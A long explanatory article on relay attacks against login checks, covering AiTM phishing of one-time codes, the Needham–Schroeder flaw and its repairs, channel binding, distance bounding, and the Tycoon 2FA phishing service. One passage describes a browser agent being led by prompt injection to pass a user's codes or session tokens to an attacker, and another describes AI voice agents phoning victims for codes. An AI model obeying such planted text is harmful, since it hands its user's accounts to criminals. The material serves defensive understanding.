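# Relayed verification: can an AI in the middle pass on codes, CAPTCHAs and challenge questions in real time?

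## What a relay attack is, and what a second channel is supposed to prove

In a relay attack, an intermediary passes a question from someone who wants proof of identity to a person who can answer it, then passes the answer back. The answer is genuine, so the check succeeds and the intermediary gets access to whatever the check protects. On the web, the usual form is adversary-in-the-middle (AiTM) phishing, in which a fake site passes a live login between the victim and the real site. Relay attacks can also happen over the phone or with CAPTCHAs.

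### One login, twice

A user, Nora, opens her bank's site and types her username and password. The bank is the verifier, which means it has to decide whether the person logging in is Nora. Since someone may have stolen the password, the bank texts a six-digit code to the phone number it has on file and asks for the code on the login page. Nora types it in. The code matches, so the bank gives her browser a session token, a long random string usually kept in a cookie. The browser sends the token with every later request so that Nora doesn't have to log in again for each page.

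In a relay attack, an attacker sits between Nora and her bank. Nora follows a link in an email to the attacker's server, which fetches the bank's real login page live and shows it to her. She types her password, and the server forwards it to the bank. The password is correct, so the bank texts a six-digit code to Nora's phone. She expects a text because she is logging in, so she types the code into the page, and the server forwards that too. The code matches, and the bank issues a session token to the attacker's server, because that is what is connected to the bank.

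Nora may never notice the attack. In *Catching Transparent Phish*, a 2021 study of the software behind such pages, Kondracki, Amin Azad and colleagues found that victims can keep using the real site through the fake one after they log in. This puts them at ease and gives the attacker more time with a working cookie.

The bank's question is the challenge, a question or random value that a verifier sends. Nora's answer is the response, which is meant to prove identity, possession or (with puzzles) humanity. In the strict sense given in the *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the user's side combines the challenge with a secret, and the result shows that it holds the secret. A texted code fits this definition only loosely, because the response is the random value itself, copied from one screen to another. Nora can therefore copy it into the wrong page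 as easily as the right one.

### What the phone proves

Six digits like these are a one-time code, a short number that works once and expires quickly. Either the verifier sends it to the user or the user's own device generates it. Texting the code is an out-of-band check, meaning one made over a second channel separate from the one being tested. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's current rules for such checks. Its *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* describes the texted secret as establishing "the claimant's control of the out-of-band device", where the claimant is whoever is trying to log in.

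The code stops someone who has only Nora's password, bought from a leaked database, because they can't read her phone. But the bank has learned less than NIST's phrase implies. It knows that somebody who can read Nora's phone has seen this code in the last few minutes, but not whether that person started the login the code belongs to.

NIST's wording is a little confusing here. It says in one place that the secret "securely binds" the operations on the two channels, and in another that typing a code by hand "does not bind" it to the session being authenticated. Both can be true, because the bank will accept the code for only one login attempt, but nothing ties that attempt to the browser Nora is using. In the second story, the attacker started the attempt.

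Acting deliberately doesn't protect Nora either. NIST counts typing in a one-time code as evidence of "authentication intent" because it requires the user to do something. The requirement is meant to stop malware from using her credentials without her knowledge. Nora did intend to log in, but she was mistaken about where she was doing it.

Some systems send the secret the other way, so the login page displays a number and the user enters it on the phone. NIST used to let users compare two numbers and tap "approve" instead, but it no longer does, because people approve without comparing, and attackers exploited this by sending requests until the victim gave in. Requiring the user to enter the number addresses that problem but doesn't stop a relay, since a fake page that mirrors the bank's page also shows the number. NIST doesn't class any out-of-band check as phishing-resistant, a term for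 login methods that don't depend on the user noticing a fake site.

Binding would close the gap by tying a response cryptographically to one site, connection, device or transaction, so that it is useless elsewhere. For phishing resistance, NIST recognises binding to the connection or to the verifier's name. Passkeys, which are login keys that work only for the site that registered them, use binding to the name.

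Session tokens have a similar weakness after login. Most are bearer tokens, so anyone who holds one can use the session. NIST's *Session Management* rules require that these secrets be inaccessible to intermediaries between the service and the user's machine, but this helps little when the bank mistakes the attacker's server for the user's machine. NIST also mentions an emerging technique, device-bound session credentials, in which the browser must keep proving that it holds a key. This should make a stolen cookie much less useful, but it would presumably help less if the attacker's machine performed the login, since the session would then be tied to that machine.

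Binding can also apply to a single payment. Hackenjos, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *FIDO2 With Two Displays*, distinguish authenticating a session from authenticating a transaction. Once a session is authenticated, the service accepts any request made in it. Transaction authentication requires the user to confirm the details of each sensitive action, ideally on another device, so an attacker who got into Nora's account would still have to get her to approve a transfer to a stranger.

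### What a relay needs

A relay attack works when these three things hold together:

- The answer can be passed on.
- It stays valid long enough to arrive.
- The verifier cannot see where it came from.

An intermediary can forward digits and spoken words without loss. It can also forward a cryptographic signature, which is only data, but the real site will reject the signature if it covers the fake site's name.

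The bank can see that the connection comes from the attacker's server and not from Nora's laptop, and Kondracki and colleagues propose ways for services to recognise such requests. Their own detector instead connects to suspicious sites and times the replies. A relay answers the opening handshake itself but has to fetch the page from a more distant server, so the gap between the two times is unusually large. Combined with traces of the encryption software in use, this gave 99.9% accuracy in the laboratory. On the open web, the detector flagged 7,081 sites over a year, of which 5,861 were false alarms, most of them parked domains at a single company that uses a similar network layout. The false alarms were under one percent of the roughly 840,000 pages checked, and the parked domains would be easy to filter out, but a bank would want to be careful about turning away customers on such evidence.

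Another idea is to check that the phone and the computer are in the same place. In *Sound-Proof*, Karapanos, Marforio and colleagues (2015) had both devices record the background noise and the phone compare the recordings, so the user had nothing to type. This works against a distant attacker who has only the password. They explicitly excluded attackers who relay a victim's login in real time. They wrote that the phone would have to detect the fake site's address to stop such attackers, and that browsers at the time offered no seamless way to do this.

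### Six digits against the clock

A six-digit code has a million possible values, so a blind guess succeeds one time in a million. NIST allows at most 100 consecutive failures before the verifier must disable the method, and requesting a fresh code does not reset the count. That leaves a guesser with about one chance in 10,000. (Where the server accepts two codes at once, to allow for delay, double it.)

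Adding two digits to the code would make it a hundred times harder to guess, but it wouldn't stop a relay. Nora would type the longer code into the fake page, and the attacker's server would pass it on. The same would happen with a 20-digit code, which is about the length at which NIST stops requiring a cap on failed attempts. NIST lists guessing and phishing as separate threats with separate remedies, and a longer code protects only against guessing.

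That leaves the lifetime. For codes that an app generates on the phone, M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues (2011), in *TOTP*, wrote the usual specification. The app and the server share a secret key K, and each counts the 30-second steps since the start of 1970:

T = ⌊current Unix time / 30⌋

code = Truncate(HMAC-SHA-1(K, T))

HMAC-SHA-1 is a keyed hash, a function whose output nobody can predict without K. Truncation shortens that output to a few digits, usually six. The server sends no challenge; the current time is used instead. Since a code may arrive just after its step has ended, M'Raihi and colleagues recommend accepting at most one earlier step. A code therefore works for 60 seconds after it first appears, and for 30 to 60 seconds after Nora reads it, depending on when in the step she looks. They also describe a looser setting that accepts two earlier steps to allow for clock drift.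 NIST's limit for out-of-band codes is ten minutes.

*A Usability Study of Five Two-Factor Authentication Methods* (Reese, Smith and colleagues, 2019) measured how long users take to answer an authentication prompt. Over two weeks, 72 people, mostly students, logged in to a mock bank, twelve with each method and twelve with a password alone. Timing ran from when the prompt loaded until the server had checked the answer, so it includes picking up the phone.

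| Code | Valid after the user reads it | Median time for the user's step (Reese and colleagues) | Least time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| App code, one earlier step accepted | 30–60 s | 15.1 s | about 15 s |
| App code, two earlier steps accepted | 60–90 s | 15.1 s | about 45 s |
| Texted code at NIST's limit | up to 600 s | 16.6 s | over 9 minutes if read promptly |

The last column shows the margin for a typical user who looks at the app at the worst moment. Slower users have less. Karapanos and colleagues cite an older figure of roughly 25 seconds for entering a code, which would leave 5 seconds in the first row.

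Software that forwards a code adds one more trip across the network, which normally takes a fraction of a second and fits into any of these margins. A person who had to read and retype the digits might need another 15 seconds, which would sometimes be too slow for an app code. The short lifetime therefore once gave some protection against attackers who relayed codes by hand. Hackenjos and colleagues point to attacks on Google and Yahoo accounts that Amnesty International reported in 2018, where the attackers got round the short validity by automating the relay.

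A verifier probably couldn't defeat relay software by making codes expire sooner, because honest users would run out of time first. Of the twelve people who used app codes in the study by Reese and colleagues, eight mentioned trouble entering the digits before they expired. Tapping "approve" on a notification is quicker, taking nearly 8 seconds on average in the university login records behind *DuoLungo* (2026), which cover 2,559 people. But a tap goes straight from the phone to the verifier, so there is no code to intercept, and all that matters is whose login the tap approves.

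### What ordinary software already did, and what AI can add

Relay attacks do not require AI. The three toolkits that Kondracki and colleagues examined fetched the real pages, recorded the password, passed on the code, saved the session cookie and kept the victim's visit going. One of them could then automatically change the password and copy data. Between March 2020 and March 2021, the researchers found 1,220 sites running such software. The weakness was known by 2005, when the security writer Bruce Schneier, quoted by Hackenjos and colleagues, warned that two-factor authentication (a password plus something like a code) "won't defend against phishing".

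So AI has least to offer in the forwarding part of a relay. With the toolkits, the attacker mainly had to contact the victim, usually by sending a message with a link. The toolkits also relied on a person to supply every answer.

One role for an AI system is to talk to the victim. An AI voice agent, software that uses speech recognition, a language model and synthetic speech to hold a phone conversation, can call Nora and ask for the code. The code still comes from her phone, and the bank still checks it the same way. Using a voice agent may change how many people an attacker can call at once and how well the caller handles awkward questions.

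An AI can also solve a challenge itself if the answer takes skill rather than a secret, as with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from bots. Attackers without such a tool had to find a human to solve the puzzle, but an attacker with one may not need to relay it at all. But an AI has the same one-in-a-million chance as anyone else of guessing a random six-digit code, so it has to get the code from Nora.

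In the remaining role, the AI is there at Nora's request. A browser agent is an AI system that operates a web browser for its user, often inside accounts where she is already logged in. It may have access to her session tokens and to her email, where some services send their codes. It can legitimately pass on an answer for her, but it can also pass one on for an attacker who has planted text in a page or message that the agent reads and treats as an instruction, a technique known as prompt injection. NIST's guidelines have no obvious place for such a delegate, since they define the claimant as a natural person. They do cover the access tokens that let an application use a service on someone's behalf, and under them a service must not treat such a token alone as evidence that the user is present.

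## Why a correct answer does not show who gave it: the Needham–Schroeder case and its repairs

A weak chess player can play two grandmasters by post and lose to at most one of them by taking White in one game and Black in the other, then copying moves between the games. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so the weak player either draws both games or wins one and loses one. The mathematician John Conway described this trick, and cryptographers still use it to explain relay attacks. Each grandmaster can tell that a strong player chose the moves he receives, but not whether the sender chose them.

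### A meal and a diamond

*Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol* (Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio, 1987) applied the same trick to identity cards. The target was a scheme by Feige, Fiat and Shamir in which a card proves that it holds a secret number without revealing anything about it (a zero-knowledge proof). In the simplest version, the verifier sends a random bit in each round, and the card returns an answer that depends on both the bit and the secret. A cheat without the secret has an even chance of passing one round and about one chance in a million of passing twenty. Shamir had told a journalist that he could visit a Mafia-owned store "a million successive times" and the owners still couldn't pass themselves off as him.

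Desmedt and his co-authors imagined a diner paying for a meal in a restaurant owned by a gang, while a gang member across town buys a diamond with a fake card. A hidden radio link joins the fake card to the restaurant's card reader. The jeweller's reader sends a question, the link carries it to the restaurant, the diner's card answers it, and the link carries the answer back. The diner thinks he has paid for his meal, but the jeweller has a valid proof that the man at the counter is the diner. They called this the mafia fraud, after Shamir's remark.

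The gang never learns the secret number, so the zero-knowledge proof works as designed. The fraud also works however many rounds the jeweller insists on, because every answer is genuine. But the fraud has to happen live. Bengio, Brassard and colleagues (1991) pointed out in *Secure Implementation of Identification Systems* that the answers are useless once the customer's card has finished.

Many people had suggested making both sides identify themselves, so that the customer would know who was receiving his answers. Bengio and colleagues replied that this adds no protection, because the gang can forward those messages too. The customer in the story already knows that he is dealing with the restaurant.

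Their own remedy was for the reader to shut the card in a metal box that blocks all radio signals until the exchange is over. An unshielded box at a crooked restaurant wouldn't help the gang, because the fake card would still be shut inside the jeweller's shielded one. The box also stops what they called the terrorist fraud, in which the cardholder willingly answers questions for an impostor elsewhere. They conceded that ordinary shielding might not be enough, since a card could perhaps communicate by ultrasound.

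### Three messages from 1978

An online bank can't put Nora's phone in a metal box, so it has to rely on the messages themselves. The best-known example of how this can fail is a protocol that Needham and Schroeder (1978) designed in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers* to let two computers confirm each other's identity. They assumed that an intruder might be able to copy, alter and replay messages on every path through the network.

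The protocol uses public-key encryption. Each computer has a public key, which anyone may use to encrypt a message to it, and a secret key, which it needs to read such messages. Four of the protocol's seven messages fetch public keys from a server. If both computers already have the keys, three messages remain. Here A is Nora's computer and B is the bank's:

1. A → B: {Na, A}Kb
2. B → A: {Na, Nb}Ka
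3. A → B: {Nb}Kb

The braces mark encrypted text, and the key follows them, so only the bank can read {Na, A}Kb. Na and Nb are nonces, random numbers that each side makes up for this one exchange.

Each nonce is a challenge, and sending it back is the response. When Na comes back in message 2, Nora's computer can conclude that the bank opened message 1, since nobody else could have read Na. When Nb comes back in message 3, the bank can conclude that Nora's computer opened message 2. Both conclusions are correct, but the bank also concludes that Nora's computer is at the other end of this exchange, which doesn't follow.

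### How the shop becomes Nora

No one published an attack on that step for seventeen years. Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, considered an intruder who is also an ordinary user of the network, with its own public key. Suppose the intruder, I, is an online shop, and Nora's computer opens a normal session with it.

| Step | Sender and receiver | Message | What happens |
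|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nora → shop | {Na, A}Ki | Nora's computer starts a session with the shop |
| 2 | Shop, posing as Nora → bank | {Na, A}Kb | The shop reads Na and encrypts it again for the bank |
| 3 | Bank → shop | {Na, Nb}Ka | The bank answers "Nora"; the shop intercepts the answer but can't read it |
| 4 | Shop → Nora | {Na, Nb}Ka | The shop forwards the answer unopened |
| 5 | Nora → shop | {Nb}Ki | Nora's computer finds the Na it expected and returns Nb to the shop |
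| 6 | Shop, posing as Nora → bank | {Nb}Kb | The shop encrypts Nb for the bank, which accepts it |

The shop hasn't broken any encryption. At step 4 it holds a message it can't read, so it gets Nora's computer to read it. That message looks exactly like the reply her computer is waiting for from the shop, because nothing in it shows that the bank wrote it.

The damage can continue after the login. Some designers had suggested using the two nonces as shared secrets to authenticate later messages, and the shop now knows both. In Lowe's example, the intruder sends the bank a message that appears to come from Nora and asks it to transfer £1,000 to the intruder.

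The repair adds the sender's name to message 2:

B → A: {B, Na, Nb}Ka

If the shop forwards this, Nora's computer opens it, finds the bank's name where the shop's should be, and stops. The shop can't change the name because it can't open the message, and it can't write a valid replacement because that would have to include Nb, which it doesn't know. Lowe conjectured that the repaired protocol was safe against any attack that didn't exploit a weakness in the encryption. A program then searched a small version of the system for attacks and found none, and a proof extended the result to systems of any size.

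The omission is odd because Needham and Schroeder had seen the danger elsewhere in the same work. In their version for shared secret keys, they required the server's reply to include the intended recipient's name, since otherwise an intruder could change the name in the request and connect the caller to the wrong party. They also put the name in the replies that deliver public keys, but left it out of message 2. They did warn that such protocols can contain "extremely subtle errors" that everyday use would probably never reveal.

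Nora's computer correctly identifies the shop as the party it is talking to throughout, just as the diner knows he is in the restaurant. The repair works because the bank puts its name inside the encrypted answer, and her computer compares that name with the party it is actually dealing with. A text message that names the bank protects Nora much less, because on a fake login page she believes she is dealing with the bank and expects to see its name. The comparison has to use the site's real address, which the software behind a passkey checks.

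### Naming the connection

Software can name the connection as well as the party. A phishing relay uses two encrypted connections, one from Nora's browser to the attacker's server and another from that server to the bank. Each connection is secure by itself, and Nora and the bank can each see only their own.

*On the Use of Channel Bindings to Secure Channels* (Williams, 2007) sets out the general remedy, channel binding. Both ends work out data that identifies the connection, and the login protocol checks, under cryptographic protection, that they have the same data. With an attacker in the middle, Nora's software and the bank would identify different connections, so the login would fail.

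The name can take two forms. A unique binding identifies one connection and never recurs. An end-point binding identifies one or both of the parties, for instance by the server's public key, and stays the same across connections. *Channel Bindings for TLS* (Altman, Williams and Zhu, 2010) defined bindings of both kinds for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic.

All this assumes that an attacker can't make two connections share a name. Williams made that a requirement, but researchers later found that tls-unique, one of the bindings defined for TLS, could have the same value on two different connections with an attacker between them. Whited (2022) defined a newer binding, tls-exporter, which works with TLS 1.3 and is now the default for TLS versions after 1.2.

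The login method also needs a place for the name. A device that computes its response from a secret key can include the name in the calculation. A six-digit code sent by text message can't include it, because the bank chose the digits without knowing which connection Nora would see.

Even a method that supports binding is vulnerable if some systems use it without binding. Asokan, Niemi and Nyberg described this problem in tunnelled authentication in the early 2000s. Some networks first set up an encrypted tunnel that proves only the server's identity, then run an older login protocol inside it to identify the user. An attacker can open a tunnel to the server, get the victim's device to run the older protocol with him outside any tunnel, and pass the device's answers through his tunnel. Each protocol may be secure on its own. Asokan and his co-authors proposed deriving the final keys from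 both the tunnel and the inner login, so that an attacker who knows only the tunnel's keys can't continue. This works only if the inner login produces a key, and not all do.

### Timing the answer

Forwarding takes time, and no signal travels faster than light. A verifier that measures the delay precisely can therefore put an upper limit on how far away the answer came from. This is distance bounding. The formula is

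d = c × (tm − td) / 2

where c is the speed of light, tm is the measured time from question to answer, and td is the time the other device needs to work out its reply. Light covers 300 metres in a microsecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so one extra microsecond corresponds to 150 metres of distance.

Hancke and Kuhn (2005), in *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol*, worked out how to do distance bounding with the contactless cards used to open doors and pay fares. A card takes several milliseconds to do its cryptography, and an uncertainty of one millisecond in the timing would make the distance uncertain by 150 kilometres. They therefore moved the slow work to the beginning. The reader sends a nonce, and both sides use it with a shared secret key to calculate two strings of n bits. In the fast part that follows, the reader sends a random bit. If it is 0, the card immediately returns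 the next bit of the first string, and if it is 1, the next bit of the second. The card discards the unused bit from the other string, and they repeat this exchange n times.

An attacker standing at the reader can't wait for an answer from a distant card, so he has to question the card in advance, guessing what the reader will ask. Half the time he guesses right and has the correct answer ready. Otherwise the card has already discarded the bit he needs, and he has to guess the answer, which works half the time. His chance of answering correctly is 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4 in each round, and (3/4)^n for all n rounds.

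The earlier protocol by Brands and Chaum, as Hancke and Kuhn describe it, is stricter because it ends with the card authenticating all the questions it received and all its answers. An attacker who questioned the card in advance succeeds only if he guessed every question correctly, which has a probability of (1/2)^n for n questions.

| Rounds | With closing message, (1/2)^n | Without closing message, (3/4)^n |
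|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 315 |
| 32 | 1 in about 4.3 billion | 1 in 9,955 |

Without the closing message, it takes 49 rounds to give better security than Brands and Chaum's 20. The extra rounds are easy to add because each is a single bit. Hancke and Kuhn suggest at least 80 rounds, which reduces the attacker's chance of success to about one in 10 billion.

Building the radio is harder than doing the arithmetic. The common contactless cards of the time had so little bandwidth that timing could locate them only to within about a kilometre. Timing is even less precise in software further up the system, because error correction and retransmission blur the arrival times. The authors therefore proposed using very short radio pulses and building the timing into the radio hardware. Ultrasound would make the measurement easier because sound is so slow, but an attacker could send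 the signal most of the way by radio to make it arrive early.

Both protocols also assume that the cardholder isn't helping the attacker. A cardholder who gives the answers in advance to an accomplice near the reader can appear to be close by, so distance bounding of this kind doesn't stop terrorist fraud.

The same idea would catch the chess player. Dimitrakakis and Mitrokotsa (2015), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, suggest fixing in advance when each grandmaster must move and checking that the moves arrive on time. Timing doesn't work for a person answering a security question, because td is then several seconds long and nobody knows it exactly. In the study by Reese and colleagues, users took about 15 seconds to type a code. Light needs only about 0.13 seconds to reach the far side of the Earth and return, so even a hesitation that short could hide a relay anywhere on the planet. A suspicious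 bank might sometimes notice an odd pause, because real networks are slower than light and an intermediary that has to listen and speak adds more delay. But honest customers pause too, and the bank can't use a pause to limit how far away the person answering might be.

A distance limit would also probably do little for an online bank, whose customers are expected to be far away. Timing is useful for doors and tills, where part of the check is whether someone is present.

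### Comparing a short string

People are too slow for distance bounding, but they can compare a few digits. Vaudenay's *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels Based on Short Authenticated Strings* showed in 2005 how much security comparing digits can provide. In one example, a traveller in an airport lounge wants to print a confidential document over a wireless link. The laptop needs the printer's public key, but an attacker could replace the key in transit. The printer has a small screen, and the traveller can see that the screen belongs to the right printer.

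The obvious solution is to display a fingerprint of the key, which would need about 160 bits, or sixteen short words, to be safe. An attacker could quickly get round a short fingerprint of 15 bits by generating keys until one matched it, which would take about 33,000 tries on average.

Vaudenay avoids this with a commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. It fixes a value that the other side can't yet read and the sender can't later change. For a string of k bits, the exchange goes as follows:

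1. The printer picks a random number Ra of k bits. It sends its key along with a commitment to the key and Ra.
2. The laptop picks its own random number Rb and sends it.
3. The printer opens the commitment, which reveals Ra.
4. The printer displays Ra ⊕ Rb, meaning the two numbers combined bit by bit. The traveller types this into the laptop, which checks it against its own result.

To substitute a key, an attacker has to run separate exchanges with the printer and the laptop and make both produce the same string. If he finishes with the printer first, he must commit to his number before he sees the laptop's. If he starts with the laptop, he must send the printer a number before the printer reveals Ra. Either way, he has to choose his number while one random value is still hidden from him. Vaudenay proved that his chance of success in a single attempt is at most 2^-k, plus a negligible chance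 of breaking the commitment.

For 15 bits, that is one chance in 32,768. For 20 bits, the length *Security without Trusted Third Parties* (2025) uses as an example, it is about one in a million. The risk grows quickly with repeated attempts, because the attacker can try to match any exchange on one side with any exchange on the other. Three exchanges on each side make nine pairs, which at 15 bits gives him about one chance in 3,600, close to the odds of guessing a four-digit PIN in three tries. For a network of a million devices that each run the protocol a thousand times, Vaudenay calculated that it would take 50 bits to keep the risk to any one device near one in a thousand.

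A short string like this resembles the code on Nora's phone, but it needn't be secret, so an eavesdropper gains nothing by hearing it. It also depends on what the two machines actually sent each other, so the two results differ if someone is in the middle. Nora's code must stay secret until she uses it, and it is the same whichever server her browser has reached.

The protocol assumes that nobody can forge or alter the string on the trusted channel, although an attacker may delay or replay it. Besides a printer's screen, Vaudenay suggests a signed fax, a postcard or a voice message from someone whose voice the listener knows, though convincing voice imitation makes the voice message doubtful. Someone also has to compare the strings, and people may approve without looking, as they did with login prompts. If the traveller types the string instead, the laptop does the comparison and avoids that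 problem.

### What a cleverer intermediary gains

An AI system in the middle could make several of these assumptions less safe. It might persuade a cardholder to cooperate, or imitate the voice that reads out a string. Conway's chess player needed a second grandmaster, but could use a chess program instead today.

Vaudenay's bound applies to every attacker who lacks the computing power to break the commitment, whatever their strategy. Lowe's repair depends on the shop being unable to guess a random number it has never seen, and distance bounding depends on the speed of light. These results concern where an answer comes from and which exchange it belongs to, so they apply to any intermediary, however clever, as long as their assumptions hold.

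## Tycoon 2FA: one-time codes passed through a fake login page

Tycoon 2FA was a phishing service that rented live login relays to criminals, who used them mainly to break into Microsoft 365 and Gmail accounts. It appeared in August 2023 and became one of the largest phishing operations in the world. On 4 March 2026, Microsoft, Europol and several security companies announced that they had taken down its core infrastructure, but the service was active again within days. "2FA" is short for two-factor authentication, a form of multi-factor authentication (MFA), which is any login that requires more than one kind of proof, such as a password and a texted code.

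Microsoft found the developers advertising subscriptions on the messaging apps Telegram and Signal, starting at $120 for ten days or $350 for a month. Subscribers got ready-made fake login pages, relay servers, and a web panel that listed the victims and whether each login had worked. They had to arrange the phishing emails separately, and many paid another criminal service to send them.

### How the password and code reached the real site

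Tycoon's relay, as Microsoft describes it, worked like the one on Nora's bank login. Suppose she follows a link in an email about a shared document at work and lands on a copy of Microsoft's login page. The kit immediately passes her password and then her code to the real service, and keeps the session cookie. It can also copy a number-matching prompt onto the fake page, so Nora approves the attacker's login when she answers on her phone. Microsoft says the kit could get past "nearly all commonly deployed MFA methods", including texted codes, app codes and push notifications. It recommends phishing-resistant MFA, such as security keys and passkeys.

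### Why the session token is the real prize

The session token stays useful long after Nora's code has expired. If she changes her password, the attacker can stay logged in unless somebody also ends the account's open sessions.

The attacker can use that time to make the access last. Microsoft saw attackers register their own authenticator apps on stolen accounts, which would let them answer later challenges without Nora. They also created mailbox rules. In *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown*, the security company CrowdStrike describes rules and folders that hid fraudulent emails from the account's owner. Changing the password doesn't undo any of this, so Microsoft advises victims to revoke every session, check for unfamiliar MFA devices, delete the rules and reverse any changes to payroll details.

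Attackers can also use a stolen account to find their next victims. In *Disruption targets Tycoon 2FA, popular AiTM PhaaS*, Proofpoint, an email security company that assisted the takedown, describes attackers who sent links to the fake pages from one hijacked account and then tried to take over more. The recipients often knew the sender, and the email came from that person's real account.

### What the published numbers count

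Most of the widely quoted figures come from Microsoft's *Defending the gates*, its announcement of the takedown. They count quite different things.

| Figure | Whose figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 62% by mid-2025 | Microsoft | Tycoon 2FA's share of the phishing attempts Microsoft blocked |
| Over 500,000 a month | Microsoft | Organisations that the emails reached |
| About 96,000 since 2023 | Microsoft | Distinct victims, over 55,000 of them Microsoft customers |
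| Almost 100,000 | Microsoft, as cited by Proofpoint | Organisations that criminals got into |
| 330 | Microsoft | Domains that Microsoft seized |

The 62% covers only phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked, so it shows how heavily criminals used the kit against Microsoft's customers, but not how often they succeeded. The kit's share of all phishing could be different, because other companies also block phishing and some attempts get past everyone.

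The figures for victims and organisations are oddly close. If both are right as worded, nearly every victim belonged to a different organisation, which seems unlikely when attackers used one stolen account to reach the next. The announcement doesn't define "victim", so the two figures may be the same estimate described in two ways.

Comparing victims with emails gives a rough idea of the success rate. The kit had 96,000 known victims from August 2023 to the takedown, or about 3,100 a month. The second-quarter edition of Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports that the kit averaged 15.1 million messages a month in the second half of 2025. That would be roughly one known victim for every 5,000 messages. The true rate could be quite different, because volumes were probably lower in the early months and some victims will never have been identified. Even at that rate, a subscription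 was cheap enough that a customer could probably profit from very few successful logins.

### The takedown and the delayed collapse

Microsoft acted under a US court order, and police in six European countries seized more of the infrastructure. CyberScoop's *Global coalition dismantles Tycoon 2FA phishing kit* (2026) reported a civil complaint against the alleged creator and four unnamed associates. Microsoft's co-plaintiff was Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share threat information. Criminals using the kit had successfully phished more than 100 of its members. Selena Larson, a researcher at Proofpoint, told CyberScoop that she expected a significant decrease, and that the brand would suffer even if the operators rebuilt.

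At first they seemed to rebuild very quickly. CrowdStrike found that activity fell to 25% of its earlier level on 4 and 5 March, then fully recovered. The company measured activity by the number of compromised cloud accounts its staff had to deal with, and it handled at least 30 suspected Tycoon incidents between 4 and 6 March. Some of the domains involved had been active since 2025, so the seizure had probably missed them.

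Microsoft's count of emails fell more slowly but much further. Microsoft published totals for some months and percentage changes for others, so the message counts for January, March and April are calculated from the percentages, and the July change from the totals.

| Period | Tycoon 2FA messages detected by Microsoft | Change on the month before |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | 15.1 million a month on average | |
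| January 2026 | about 6.2 million | −54% |
| February | 8.9 million | +44% |
| March (takedown on the 4th) | about 7.6 million | −15% |
| April | about 5.9 million | −22% |
| May | 1.5 million | −74% |
| June | 1.2 million | −20% |
| July | about 21,000 | −98% |

The February and July totals come from the third-quarter edition of Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026). CrowdStrike's finding is consistent with this table because it covers only the first days and weeks after the takedown, when email volume had barely dropped, and because it counts break-ins, which can continue for a while even with fewer emails.

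The takedown accounts for a little less of the decline in Tycoon's email volume than Microsoft's figures suggest. Microsoft says volume in June was down 92% since the operation began, but its baseline is the average for late 2025. By February, volume was already 41% below that baseline. Microsoft had attributed the January drop partly to the season and perhaps to its action that month against RedVDS, a service that many Tycoon customers used to send their emails. Measured from February, the fall to June was about 86%. It's also unclear why the steepest drops came in May and July, two and four months after the seizure. And Microsoft can only count the messages it recognises as Tycoon's, so if the developers had rewritten or renamed the kit, the real decline would be smaller than the reported one.

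Overall phishing volume stayed about the same as Tycoon 2FA declined. Microsoft detected 7.6 billion phishing emails in the second quarter of 2026 and 7.3 billion in the third, including nearly 3 billion in September. Some attackers moved to device-code phishing, in which they get the victim to approve the attacker's login on the real site.

Microsoft saw no single service replace Tycoon at a comparable scale by the end of June, but several smaller ones were operating by the autumn. In August The Hacker News' *Mirage2FA Surge Hits 4,500 US and EU Companies* (2026) reported more than 9,000 "potential" session thefts by a kit called Mirage2FA. In September IntelFusions' *Phishing service switches off security keys to beat MFA* (2026) described what researchers at CloudSEK found when they got into the control panel of a service called BigBear 2.0. It held 4,148 session cookies and 1,032 passwords,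 and it recorded 474 logins in which the relay had defeated MFA from start to finish. The last number is the best count of successful relays, since one login can produce several cookies. (As the title suggests, a security key protects an account less well if the service will also accept something weaker.)

Some operations are larger but harder to compare. Group-IB, another security company, found more than 100,000 phishing pages built with a kit called Outsider between December 2025 and May 2026. The kit can relay logins, but the number of pages is a poor guide to how many logins it relayed. Figures for the Chinese-language market that Microsoft and its partners disrupted in October have the same limitation. *Microsoft and partners disrupt vast Chinese-language phishing kit ecosystem* (Kapko, 2026) reports its output as more than a billion messages to over 75,000 organisations in less than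 ten months.

### What login challenges stopped in 2019

Before services like Tycoon became common, a texted code stopped most phishing. Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, measured this at Google, which asks for extra proof when a login looks suspicious. They tested fourteen types of challenge against more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack accounts. Google published some of the rates in *How Effective Is Basic Account Hygiene at Preventing Hijacking?* (2019):

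| Challenge | Automated bots blocked | Bulk phishing blocked | Targeted attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code texted to the recovery phone | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's device | 100% | 99% | 90% |

About a quarter of targeted attacks got past a texted code. The device prompt let through 1% of bulk phishing attacks, compared with 4% for the texted code. Tapping a prompt produces no code for a phisher to collect, which may explain part of the difference.

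The challenges also made it harder for honest users to sign in. In a sample of 1.2 million, 52% failed to sign in at first, although Doerfler and colleagues found that 97% got into their accounts within a short time. In one experiment, 38% of users didn't have their phone with them when Google asked for it. A service that challenged every login would catch more attackers but lock out more customers.

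The 96% figure for bulk phishing comes from a period when most phishers probably collected passwords and tried them later. A texted code works well against that, since the victim may have closed the page by then. Live relays existed but were less common. The 1,220 sites that Kondracki and colleagues found in the year to March 2021 are few by 2026 standards. The researchers were counting sites, which ran a handful of kits between them, though news reports often described them as 1,200 "toolkits".

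The Record's *More than 1200 phishing toolkits capable of intercepting 2FA detected* predicted that most phishing operations would eventually add live relays. By mid-2025 one relay service, Tycoon 2FA, accounted for 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked. Attackers once had to set up and maintain their own relay server, but Tycoon's customers could rent one that somebody else maintained. Google's figures are still good evidence about bots, but its 96% is no longer a safe estimate of how much bulk phishing a texted code will stop.

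### Does this make MFA useless?

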